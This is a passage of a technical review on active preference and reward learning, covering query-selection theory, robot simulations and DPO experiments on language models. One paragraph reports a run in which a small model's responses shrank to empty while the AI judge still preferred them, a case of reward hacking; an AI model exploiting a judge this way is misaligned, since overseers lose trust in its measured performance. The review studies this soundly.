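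In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the number of comparisons a learner needs depends on two properties of the data: how far apart the rewards are and how well the comparisons connect the options. A random pool may be good in both respects. Das and colleagues proved that a bad pool exists, but their theorem does not show how often real pools resemble it. For their dialogue experiment, they assembled a training set in which 4,500 of the 8,000 pairs had similar rewards, and they acknowledge that random sampling is more likely to do badly in such a setting. Oh and colleagues found random pairs hard to beat on responses that modern language models had just written.

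### Uncertain pairs and undecided pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to the worst-prompt measure for another reason. A learner can have a gap of zero if it always identifies the best reply, even if it cannot tell the second best from the third. Zhao and Jun want the learner to order every pair in the pool correctly.

For that goal, the pair with the largest U may not be the best one to ask about. Suppose the learner calculates that reply A beats reply B by between 0.5 and 2.5, and that the difference between C and D lies somewhere from −0.2 to 0.4. It is less certain about the size of the first difference, but it already knows that A is better. It should ask about C and D. Zhao and Jun therefore choose the mix of questions that minimizes

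max over pairs of U(z) / |true reward difference|

The learner does not know the true reward differences, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm estimates them as it goes. The number of questions it needs grows roughly with the square of this ratio, so if a pair's reward difference were half as large, settling that pair would take about four times as many questions. Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in their bound is the best possible up to a constant, if reward differences stay below some limit.

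Their rule directs questions towards near-ties, where people answer least reliably and a mistake loses the least reward. This is sensible for a learner that must order every pair, but a learner aiming for low minimax regret could leave many near-ties undecided.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

The algorithm of Das and colleagues can search the whole pool of prompts, but the threshold algorithm of Ji and colleagues must take prompts as they arrive. For each prompt, the threshold algorithm draws one reply at random and pairs it with the reply that looks best after a generous allowance for uncertainty. It then measures its uncertainty about the pair, using nearly the same quantity U, and compares the result with a threshold Γ.

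Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner asks at most about d²/Δ² questions, however many prompts arrive. Here d is again the number of features, and Δ is the smallest nonzero difference in reward between a prompt's best reply and any of its other replies. The learner's total regret over all the prompts is at most about d²/Δ. Both bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

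In the proof, each question with U above Γ removes a certain amount of uncertainty, so with d directions the learner can ask only about d/Γ² such questions. Ji and colleagues then set Γ to about Δ/√d, which is low enough that whenever the learner doesn't ask, its pick is less than Δ worse than the best reply. No inferior reply is that close to the best, so the pick must be the best reply. Substituting this Γ into d/Γ² gives a limit of about d²/Δ² questions.

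With 10 features, d²/Δ² is 10,000 when Δ is 0.1 and a million when Δ is 0.01. A single prompt with two nearly equal replies can therefore multiply the bound by a hundred, even though choosing the worse reply would lower the reward by only 0.01. Setting the learner's threshold also requires knowing Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying a range of values, which could use up questions.

Ji and colleagues' theoretical analysis compares their method with a learner that asks on all T rounds, whose regret grows like d√T. They do not analyse a learner that asks at random moments, so their theorem does not show whether choosing questions by uncertainty is better than choosing them at random. Their practical version for language models replaces U with the model's estimate of the reward difference, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not cover this version.

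### Exploring first and asking afterwards

A robot must also learn which situations it can reach. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2022) separates this from learning the reward. The learner first explores without any reward, focusing on what it has seen least, and records the situations and actions it encounters. It then asks a person to label selected actions as good or bad.

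The learner chooses each question by considering pairs of reward models that nearly agree on the questions already chosen. It asks about the recorded action on which two such models could disagree most. This calculation does not use the person's answers, so the learner can submit all its questions in one batch.

Kong and Yang prove that the learner needs at most about

H × dim² / Δ²

labels to find nearly optimal behaviour with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in the task, and dim measures the complexity of the models the learner considers, which is roughly the number of features if they are linear. Δ has a different meaning here: the person labels every action correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by more than Δ. For a person who is always at least 80% reliable, Δ is 0.3 and 1/Δ² is about 11. At 55% reliability, 1/Δ² is 400.

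The bound does not depend on how complicated the environment is or how close to optimal the behaviour must be, because the true reward of each action is either 0 or 1. Once the learner's estimate of the probability of a "good" label is off by less than Δ, it is on the correct side of one half, and the learner knows the reward exactly. Reducing the error ε in the behaviour takes more practice runs, whose number grows like 1/ε², but no more labels, so the method saves the person's time but not the robot's.

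The assumption would fail if an arm passed the laptop at exactly the distance where the person starts to mind, because the label could go either way. Kong and Yang also do not prove a lower limit for a learner that draws its questions at random from the same recorded actions. In a small simulation, their targeted learner needed about 70 labels to get within 0.02 of the best behaviour, while a passive learner needed about 200.

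### Features that never need a question

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) is the closest formal treatment of asking about some features rather than all of them. In it, a robot might change features of its surroundings on the way to its goal, such as by dirtying a carpet or leaving a door open. The person regards each feature as either free to change or locked. The robot knows the status of some features and treats the others as locked until it gets permission. Zhang and colleagues reject exhaustive querying as "unbearably tedious" for the person.

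In one example, the robot has to turn off a switch across the room. It first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change. The quickest route crosses the carpet, so the robot adds the carpet to a list of relevant features. It then plans again with the carpet locked. On the new route it would move a box and open a door, so it adds those to the list. It keeps locking combinations of listed features and replanning until it finds no new ones. The final list contains the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or another door, because it wouldn't change them whatever it learned about the other features.

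Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every relevant feature. For any set of locks, the robot has already found the best plan under just the locks on listed features. That plan changes no unknown feature outside the list, so it also respects the remaining locks and is still the best plan when they apply. The number of plans to compute can double with each relevant feature, but in the example, shortcuts let the robot skip 11 of the 16 combinations.

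The list may still be longer than the person has patience for, so the robot asks about at most k features at once. It chooses them by minimax regret. For each possible set, it calculates the most it could lose by asking about that set instead of another, and it picks the set for which this loss is smallest.

Suppose the robot has a safe route that takes 10 minutes, a route over the carpet that takes 6, and a route through a closed door that takes 7. It can ask about one feature. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the robot takes the safe route when it could have crossed the carpet, which wastes 4 minutes. If it asks about the carpet, it wastes at most 3 minutes, so it asks about the carpet. Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot can discard many sets of questions without evaluating them and still find the best set. For instance, once it has found the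 plan that would be worst to miss after asking one set, it can rule out any other set that covers no more of that plan's features.

They tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a grid with ten carpets. The alternatives included asking about k randomly chosen relevant features, asking about k randomly chosen unknown features, and asking nothing. They measured worst-case regret, which their method is designed to minimize, so no alternative could do better, and the size of the advantage is more informative. Among the cases they report, choosing features carefully helped most when all ten were relevant and the robot could ask about only four. As k approached ten, random questions did nearly as well, and at ten, targeted and random questions both cover every carpet, which is exhaustive querying.

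The guarantee requires the robot to know exactly how its actions affect the world, and the person to answer without error. It also benefits from a cautious default, in which the robot leaves a feature alone if it hasn't asked about it, so skipping a useful question loses time but does no harm. Skipping a question is riskier in the coffee task, where an arm that never asks may pass too close to the laptop.

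*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* extends the approach to a robot that starts without a safe plan. The robot tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. The paper proves that its objectives are adaptive submodular, meaning that earlier answers never make a question more valuable. Information gain does not meet this condition.

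### Linear rewards and attentive people

Das and colleagues defend the linear reward by arguing that engineers can keep a language model fixed and train only a final linear layer on top of it, but they add that in practice engineers need to train the rest of the model too. They extend their method to broader families of preference models, but in the linear case the extended method's bound is looser by a factor of √κ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that such methods rely on local approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these are when the reward model is a deep network.

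A second assumption is that the learner has the right model of how people answer. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies the case where the rationality coefficient β depends on the person's attention. For small differences in reward, the information in a comparison is proportional to β², so if β is half its usual value, 100 answers give only as much information as 25 normally would. If attention can fall to zero, no fixed number of questions guarantees that the learner will identify even which of two options the person prefers.

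This matters for any learner that relies on U, because U falls after each question however carefully the person answered. If people pay little attention to the laptop, the laptop needs a larger share of the questions, but the learner cannot detect this from U.

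## Simulated experiments on which behaviours to compare

Most theorems about targeted questions assume a reward that is linear in known features, but many experiments with simulated robots use a neural network that predicts reward directly from the robot's position and movement. A simulated person compares two short stretches of behaviour at a time, and the researchers check whether the learner does better when it picks the pairs than when they are drawn at random. Sometimes it does much better and sometimes no better.

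### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

A neural network trained on comparisons makes a single prediction about each new pair, but doesn't reliably indicate how well the earlier answers support it. Researchers often address this by training an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same answers from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar for pairs that resemble those the person has already judged, and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The ensemble thus serves as a rough posterior, with each network representing one plausible reward function.

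Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measure disagreement by counting votes. If a fraction p of the networks predict that the person will prefer the first option, the score is

Disagreement = p(1 − p)

With five networks, a unanimous vote scores 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.16 and a 3–2 split scores 0.24. The learner scores many candidate pairs and asks about the highest-scoring one.

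This estimate is crude because five networks can produce only those three scores, and the score is zero if all five make the same mistake. Dropout is an alternative that needs less computation. The learner trains one network, switches off a random part of it for each prediction, and measures how much the predictions vary. Shin and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, and disagreement with information gain, and found that ensemble disagreement worked best.

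Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made ensemble disagreement popular with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from comparisons. They also ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, in which they drew pairs at random instead of choosing them by disagreement. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. But in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that uses simulated people, choosing pairs by disagreement or by the entropy of the predicted answer did better than drawing them at random, while choosing pairs only for variety did not.

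Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that elaborate schemes for choosing which behaviours to compare have often beaten random selection only slightly. Later experiments suggest several reasons for this.

### Five estimates of uncertainty

One reason is that the learner may have a poor estimate of its own uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares targeted and random pairs under five different estimates. Two of them are an ensemble of five networks and dropout. The others are:

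- **Laplace approximation.** The learner trains one network and assumes that the plausible weights form a bell-shaped distribution around the result.
- **LLMCMC (last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo).** The learner trains one network, then samples many versions of its final layer, favouring those that explain the answers well.
- **PreferenceEKF.** This is the paper's own method. It keeps a bell-shaped posterior over 200 combinations of the network's weights and revises it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements.

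The 12 tasks involved walking robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each learner started with eight answered comparisons and received answers to 60 more from a pool of 150,000. The targeted learners selected comparisons by information gain, and the random learners selected them at random. The simulated person answered wrongly about 5% to 15% of the time. The researchers measured how well each learner predicted 3,000 other comparisons throughout the questioning, and repeated everything with 12 random seeds.

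| Uncertainty estimate | Average gain from targeted pairs over random pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| LLMCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if targeting made no difference. Targeting clearly helped three of the learners. It did not help dropout, and for PreferenceEKF the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

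The ensemble gained the most from targeting, but PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher when both used targeted pairs. Targeting added only about 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, so with random pairs it was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with targeted pairs. In this experiment, changing how a learner used the answers could matter more than changing how it chose the questions.

For both PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC, the two strongest learners, targeted pairs beat random ones when the researchers scored pairs by information gain, but not when they used disagreement or entropy.

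The researchers then used the learned rewards to train the simulated robots, which performed about equally well whichever learner had produced the rewards. As in the experiments on regret, a more accurate reward function did not necessarily lead to better behaviour. This may be partly because the robots learned from fixed sets of recorded behaviour. Shin and colleagues found that in many benchmarks of this kind, replacing every reward with zero leaves the trained robot about as good as before. If the recordings mostly show competent behaviour, the robot can do well by imitating them. But in most of the 12 tasks, training with the true reward did better than training with zero rewards, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

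### Forty answers instead of three hundred

Simple uncertainty scores can also favour pairs that give the learner no information. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, dealt with this problem in model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller plans a short way ahead and makes only the first move of the best plan. It compares plans using an objective function, which the learner infers from preference comparisons.

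If P is the learner's predicted probability that the person prefers the first path, its uncertainty about the answer is

U = 0.5 − |P − 0.5|

U is highest when P is 0.5, so, like volume removal, it favours pairs of nearly identical paths. El Hasnaouy and colleagues therefore multiply U by a measure of variety, which is the distance between the two paths plus the distance between the pair and the most similar pair the person has already judged. Using both distances gave better results than using either alone.

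In a simulated experiment, a controller had to bring three masses connected by springs to rest. The simulated person preferred whichever path settled sooner, broke ties in favour of the one that used less force, and never made a mistake. The learner started with 20 answered comparisons and chose 20 more from a pool of 280. It then produced a better controller than a learner that drew its 20 additional comparisons at random.

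It also did about as well as a learner that had the answers to all 300 comparisons. In runs from 200 new starting positions, the simulated person preferred the 40-answer controller 101 times. That controller settled in 8.5 steps on average, compared with 8.9 for the 300-answer controller, and its slowest run took 13 steps, compared with 17.

The count of 40 comparisons leaves out some help the learner received. After each answer, the researchers fitted the objective function twice, from different starting values, and kept the version whose controller settled faster in tests. They acknowledge that in practice a person would have to make this choice, which would add about 20 comparisons. The total of about 60 would still be far fewer than 300. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers only one small system and a person who makes no errors.

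El Hasnaouy and colleagues also tested a learner that generates new paths instead of choosing from a pool. It picks a starting position far from earlier ones, runs its latest controller from there, and asks the person to compare the resulting path with one from a randomly chosen earlier controller. This learner also matched the 300-answer controller: the simulated person preferred its path from 98 of the 200 starting positions. Because it doesn't calculate its uncertainty about the answer, its success is evidence for asking about new situations and current behaviour, not for using uncertainty scores.

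### When the learner cannot predict what it will show

In the spring experiment, the learner could see both paths before it asked. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider devices such as exoskeletons, where a person may care about how tired they get but the learner cannot know how tiring a setting is until the person tries it. The learner has to learn both how settings affect outcomes and how much the person values those outcomes. For each query, the person tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one.

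The researchers simulated 30 people, using a device with eight adjustable settings and eight outcomes. They counted how many queries the learner needed before it wrongly predicted only 10% of new comparisons, using a test set with equal numbers of comparisons at four levels of difficulty. They compared three strategies:

- **Random querying**, which draws the new setting by chance, needed 958 queries.
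- **Mutual information**, another name for information gain, needed 563. It scores each setting as if the outcome will be exactly what the learner predicts.
- **Boundary lookahead**, the researchers' own method, needed 413.

Boundary lookahead first lists settings that the person might or might not prefer to the current one and whose outcomes the learner could predict better with more trials. For each setting it might try next, it simulates the result, updates its models of the outcomes and of the person, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain across the whole list. It then picks the setting expected to reduce this uncertainty the most. A query can therefore score well because it improves the learner's model of the device, if that will help the learner ask better questions about the person later.

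At two minutes per trial, boundary lookahead would save a person about 18 hours compared with random querying. But its 413 trials would still take nearly 14 hours, which is too long for most uses. Much of this effort goes into close calls. On a test set without the two hardest levels, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 queries.

Mutual information did not always beat random querying. It needed more queries when the researchers tested the largest number of outcomes, and when they used only the easiest test comparisons. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, the reward functions in the learner's posterior disagree most about regions where the learner has almost no data and is extrapolating. A learner that looks for disagreement will ask about those regions, even if the answers are of little use elsewhere. Random settings cover the whole range, and the learner learned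 more from them about how settings affect outcomes than it did with mutual information.

Better questions also cannot make up for a reward model that is too simple. When Park and Collins gave the learner a linear reward model, its error levelled off above 10% even with boundary lookahead, because the simulated people's preferences were not linear.

### Behaviour the robot no longer produces

In many experiments the robot learns to act while it is still learning the reward. It stores everything it has done, including its clumsy early attempts, and the learner picks pairs to compare from this store. Hu and colleagues argue that these pairs are often irrelevant to what the robot is trying to improve.

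They demonstrated this with an agent that had to move in a straight line to a goal in a 10-by-10 square. They ran an existing method, PEBBLE, once with randomly drawn segments of behaviour and once with the segments that caused the most disagreement. In both cases the segments usually came from parts of the square that the agent no longer visited. The answers might improve the reward function overall, but they did little to help the agent on its next attempt.

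Their solution is to draw pairs at random from only the most recent behaviour, usually the last ten recorded runs. They tested this on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks against PEBBLE and a later method, SURF, which both chose pairs by disagreement from a much longer history. With the same number of queries, the learner that asked random questions about this more relevant behaviour did substantially better on all six tasks than the two that targeted their questions.

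Besides changing the queries, Hu and colleagues changed how the robot reused its experience, and they created extra training examples from each answer, so the comparison did not test the queries alone. When they added these changes one at a time, restricting the queries to recent behaviour helped, but the full improvement also depended on giving recent experience more weight in the robot's training.

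Hu and colleagues tested whether a robot that asks only about its current behaviour misses something better that it did earlier. They drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store of recorded behaviour, and performance fell. Old behaviour contained good examples only by chance, so many of those queries were wasted.

*DUO*, by Feng, Jiang and colleagues, uses a different test of relevance. It calculates how likely the current policy is to take each action in a stored run, and draws runs with higher probabilities more often. An old run can therefore still be useful if the current policy would behave in much the same way.

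### Redundant batches

Robots in these experiments usually ask the person questions in batches. The batch methods of Biyik and colleagues avoid near-duplicate questions by comparing the features of the paths, but a neural network reward model has no list of features to compare.

Feng and colleagues compare the predicted rewards instead. For each candidate pair of segments, the learner subtracts one segment's predicted reward from the other's at every time step, which gives a sequence of differences. Asking about two pairs with similar sequences would probably give the learner much the same information, even if the robot's movements look different. The learner therefore groups similar sequences into clusters and asks only about the pair nearest the centre of each cluster. The number of clusters depends on the data, so the learner asks fewer questions when the candidate pairs are alike.

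Their full method, which also selects for relevance and uncertainty, outperformed five earlier methods on most of seven walking and manipulation tasks. On a door-opening task, its final performance was about the same as the others', but it used only about 2,760 queries while they used almost their whole budget. Removing any one of the three parts worsened performance.

Some of the improvement came from asking fewer questions in each batch, which made the budget last longer, so more of the questions concerned the robot's later behaviour. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' questions in the same way on a task with a four-legged robot, those methods improved too, but still performed worse.

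The study had no baseline that drew pairs at random from all stored behaviour. The closest baseline was Hu and colleagues' method, which draws pairs at random from recent behaviour. It was the strongest competitor and did slightly better on a running task. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from asking about relevant behaviour, and that targeting uncertain pairs adds a smaller amount.

### Noisy answers

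Information gain separates what the learner doesn't know about the person from the person's own indecision, which simpler scores can fail to do. Suppose three networks each give a 50% chance that the person will choose the first option. The answer would teach the learner little, because the networks all make the same prediction. If they instead predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the answer would help to show which network is right.

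The entropy of the average prediction is one bit for both the informative pair and the toss-up, so a learner that chooses by entropy cannot distinguish them. Counting votes can also mislead, because predictions of 49%, 51% and 51% count as a 2–1 split even though the networks almost agree. Feng and colleagues use the difference between the highest and lowest predictions, which is 0.8 for the informative pair and 0 for the toss-up.

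When Park and Collins added noise, every strategy needed more queries, but the relative advantage of the targeted ones grew. The targeted strategies score queries by information gain, which allows for the person's own indecision. The simulated people also made most of their mistakes when the two outcomes had similar rewards. They chose wrongly 24% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.2% of the time when the difference was 0.08.

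Errors that don't depend on how difficult the question is may be harder to handle. Feng and colleagues tested their method with several kinds of imperfect simulated person, and it did well with almost all of them. The exception was a person who gave the wrong answer with a fixed probability. In that case, the method did slightly worse than the random queries about recent behaviour used by Hu and colleagues.

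The PreferenceEKF experiments also used answers crowdsourced from real people. None of the five learners did better with targeted pairs than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. The researchers suspect that the people wanted different things. No single reward function can fit such answers, so a learner may treat disagreement between people as its own uncertainty and keep asking about it.

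### Choosing the moment to ask

These experiments assume that the learner will use its whole budget of questions. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, study a robot that can ask a question at any moment during a task and must decide whether each question is worth the interruption. The robot has already learned how to act under many reward functions but doesn't know which one the person has. Each question offers the person a choice between two possible next actions.

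Their robot estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, as the assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues does, and asks only if this value of information exceeds a threshold. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one, and its passenger is equally likely to be impatient or cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 to an impatient passenger and 0 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 to the impatient passenger and 6 to the cautious one. Without asking, the car can expect 5 from either action. With a reliable answer it would get 10 or 6, for an average of 8, so the question is worth 3. On an empty road, continuing might be the best action for both passengers but worth 20 to one and 5 to the other. The answer would then be worth nothing because it wouldn't change the car's action, even though the car would be very uncertain about that action's value.

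Myers and colleagues compared this rule with two others. A random trigger asks with a fixed probability at each step. An uncertainty trigger asks whenever the value of the robot's best action varies too much across the reward functions in its posterior, as it would on the empty road.

In a grid world where an agent had to find an unknown goal, the uncertainty trigger did much worse than the random one. Myers and colleagues explain that the agent could reach the goal wherever it was, so the variation in value had little to do with which moments were important. The uncertainty trigger also follows a fixed rule, so if its score stays below the threshold in a place where the agent needs help, the agent never asks, whereas with a random trigger it eventually will.

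The value-of-information rule generally did best in the grid world. In simulated driving and in a task where a robot arm pushed a block, it scored higher than both alternatives and used fewer questions. But the rule also determined which two actions to ask about, while the other triggers in the driving task always led to questions about the two that looked best on average. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better questions rather than better timing.

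Myers and colleagues repeated the driving test with 22 real people. The car asked an average of 8.2 questions with the value-of-information rule, 8.8 with the random trigger and 10.3 with the uncertainty trigger. About 8.5 of those 10.3 questions repeated the one from the step before, presumably because the answer had not brought the car's uncertainty below the threshold. Among people who cared more about speed than about which lane they were in, the car's average speed differed from the one they wanted by 7.9% with the value-of-information rule, 11.3% with the random trigger and 14.7% with the uncertainty trigger.

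## Experiments with language model preference data

A language model can write several responses to any prompt, so a learner has an almost unlimited supply of comparisons to ask about. In a typical experiment, the model responds to many prompts, a selection rule picks some pairs of responses, and a labeller decides which response in each pair is better. Researchers use the labels to train a reward model that scores responses, or to train the language model directly.

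The usual way to train it directly is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without fitting a separate reward model. The trained model still has an implicit reward for every response y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = c log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the current model's probability of writing the response, π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability, and c is a constant. If c is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, their rewards differ by log 4, or about 1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is then an 80% chance that the labeller prefers the response that became more likely.

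Most of these experiments get their labels from an AI judge, which is either a reward model or a language model prompted to pick the better response. Like experiments with other simulated people, they can measure how many labels a learner needs from the judge, but not whether real people would find the chosen pairs harder, take longer over them or disagree with one another. Other experiments reuse labels that people gave for an existing dataset, but each pair usually has only one label, and the learner can't query a response that nobody has labelled.

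AI judges usually evaluate the finished model as well, and a model can learn to exploit a judge's faults. In one run by Oh and colleagues, a small model's responses shrank from about 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred them to the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time.

### Random pairs against wide margins

Oh and colleagues made the most direct comparison of active and random selection, in April 2026. They used DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). The prompts came from three sets of 10,000 examples, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three sizes of GPT-5 and three reward models: DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialized in safety). Each training run lasted 625 steps, and the researchers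 generally used three random seeds.

The random baseline drew pairs uniformly from responses the model had just written. The active method, which Muldrew and colleagues introduced in 2024, first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

The active method did not consistently improve the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. Random pairs produced the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. These 17 included all six combinations with GPT-5 judges. On general instructions, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on active ones, so the active version did no better than the starting model.

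The exception is stability. Oh and colleagues tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether a model was losing its general abilities. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with Beaver as judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa, but it barely changed with active pairs. The random runs varied widely because only some of them collapsed.

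Active selection did not reliably prevent collapses. On general instructions with Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. With DeBERTa as judge on the same task, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. With only three runs each, one collapse can determine the average, so the evidence that active selection prevents collapses is weak.

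The study also did not test whether a learner should ask about the most ambiguous pair. The method starts with uncertain prompts, but its second stage picks pairs whose answers the model can already predict fairly well. If two responses differ in reward by 3, the model gives one answer a 95% chance, which leaves only 0.28 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a pair with equal rewards. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, so their result counts against this particular rule and not against untested ones such as information gain.

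### Pairs that would change the model in new ways

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, also trained models with DPO on responses the models had just written, but they found that targeting helped. Their score builds on a 2025 analysis by Verma and colleagues of learning from comparisons with neural networks, which does not assume a linear reward. It has the same form as the uncertainty measure U for linear rewards, but in place of the difference between two responses' features it uses the difference between two gradients, which are the directions in which each response would push the model's weights during training:

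Score(x, y₁, y₂) = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

The matrix V adds up the gradient differences of the pairs the learner has already selected, so a pair scores highly if it would change the model in a way that earlier pairs would not. The learner updates V after every selection, without waiting for the label, which keeps near-duplicates out of a batch.

Lin and colleagues tested three language models on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and the learner chose 50 pairs for labelling. The baseline chose 50 at random. Reward models that other researchers had trained on people's preferences supplied the labels and also scored the results. Lin and colleagues report higher rewards than random selection across models and tasks, but they show the gains only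 as curves, with no overall number. With Llama-2-7B on summaries, the other methods had nearly caught up by the last round.

Lin and colleagues also tested the wide-margin method that Oh and colleagues used. It did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that wide margins are useful early, when many of the model's confident predictions are wrong and a label can correct them. Later, most of those predictions are right, so the label only confirms them. This fits the results on Llama-2, where the method performed well in the first round and badly afterwards.

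### Prompts whose best response is unclear

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose prompts by how much the learner might gain from knowing more. For each response, their method calculates a high and a low estimate of the chance that it would beat a typical response from the starting model. The score for a prompt is

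Score(x) = highest high estimate − highest low estimate

Suppose one response has a range of 0.8 to 0.9 and another 0.1 to 0.7. The learner is very unsure about the second response, but it cannot be the best, so the prompt scores only 0.1. If the ranges were 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.6, the score would be 0.4. The method takes the highest-scoring prompts and, for each one, pairs the response whose high estimate is largest with one drawn at random.

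The random baseline drew both prompts and responses uniformly. The experiments used models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini labelling the pairs and GPT-4o judging the results. The researchers evaluated each model after every 2,048 or 4,096 training examples, depending on the dataset. They report improvements of more than 13% over baselines when labels are limited, with the advantage clearest later in training. They describe their results as noisy because they could do only a few runs.

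On trivia questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, neither method raised win rates much. The targeted model declined to answer more often than the other when its answer would have been wrong, but both models rarely declined.

In a separate experiment, Mehta and colleagues used stored pairs and trained Llama-7B on 100,000 examples. A variant of their method beat random selection late in training. It also beat a rule that chose the prompts with the most variable response probabilities, which again suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor basis for choosing prompts. These results were also noisy.

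### Training a small reward model

Two other studies leave the language model unchanged and use the labels to train a small reward model. The language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the reward model learns to score.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a rule from the statistics of experimental design called D-optimality. For a batch of pairs, it calculates

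Score(batch) = det[ Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ ]

where z is the difference between two responses' features in the last layer of the reward model, p is the predicted probability that the labeller picks the first response, and det is the determinant of the matrix. The factor p(1 − p) favours undecided pairs, and the determinant favours variety.

Suppose responses can differ only in politeness and accuracy. Two toss-up questions score zero together if the responses in each differ only by one point in politeness, because neither question tests accuracy. A pair with one toss-up about politeness and one about accuracy scores 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. If the learner is already 95% sure of the answer about accuracy, the pair's score drops to about 0.012.

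In each round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 new prompts and gave every method 20,000 candidate pairs built from responses written in advance. Each method then chose 125 to 1,000 of these pairs for a reward model to label. The methods were seven scoring rules and an eighth method, apparently a random draw from the same candidates. Over five runs with embeddings from each of three language models, D-optimality ranked responses more accurately than the alternatives and varied less from run to run. It also picked better responses when choosing the best of 500. The researchers plot these gains as curves and do not give an overall number.

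All the methods learned faster when they could also compare responses to different prompts. A reward model can do this easily, since it gives every response a score, but a person might struggle to say whether a good poem is better than a good recipe.

Zhao and Jun tested a simpler version of their idea that a learner should ask about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. This version scores each pair by taking the learner's margin of error for the difference in reward and subtracting the size of the estimated difference. If the learner's range for the difference is −0.2 to 0.4, the estimate is 0.1 and the margin of error is 0.3, so the score is 0.2. If the range is 0.5 to 2.5, the estimate is 1.5 and the margin of error is 1, so the score is −0.5, and a negative score means the winner is already clear.

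This study used labels that people had given for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so it has the strongest connection to human preferences. The learner added 50 labels at a time to train a linear reward model, and the random baseline drew its pairs uniformly from the same pool. Averaged over 50 runs, the new rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimality did well at first and then stopped improving, while choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly but nearly caught up.

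Zhao and Jun then had each reward model pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models judged the picks. They measured the improvement as

100 × (score with their rule − score with the baseline) / (score with the baseline − score of a random response)

If a random response scores 1, a reward model trained on random pairs reaches 2, and the paper's reaches 2.1, the improvement is 10%. The paper's rule scored higher than all five baselines at all three label budgets, but some of the confidence intervals include zero. As with the accuracy results, the paper shows the size of the gains only in charts.

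Asking only about near-ties can also work very badly. In a test with artificial data, Zhao and Jun made the 40 closest pairs differ in much the same way. A learner that always asked about near-ties kept choosing those pairs, learned little about the other 60, and did far worse than the other methods, including random selection.

### When a wide gap is useful

Wide margins do not give poor results in every experiment. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models, then chose one pair per prompt for an AI judge to compare. Every selection method covered the same prompts, so the experiment tests only the choice of responses.

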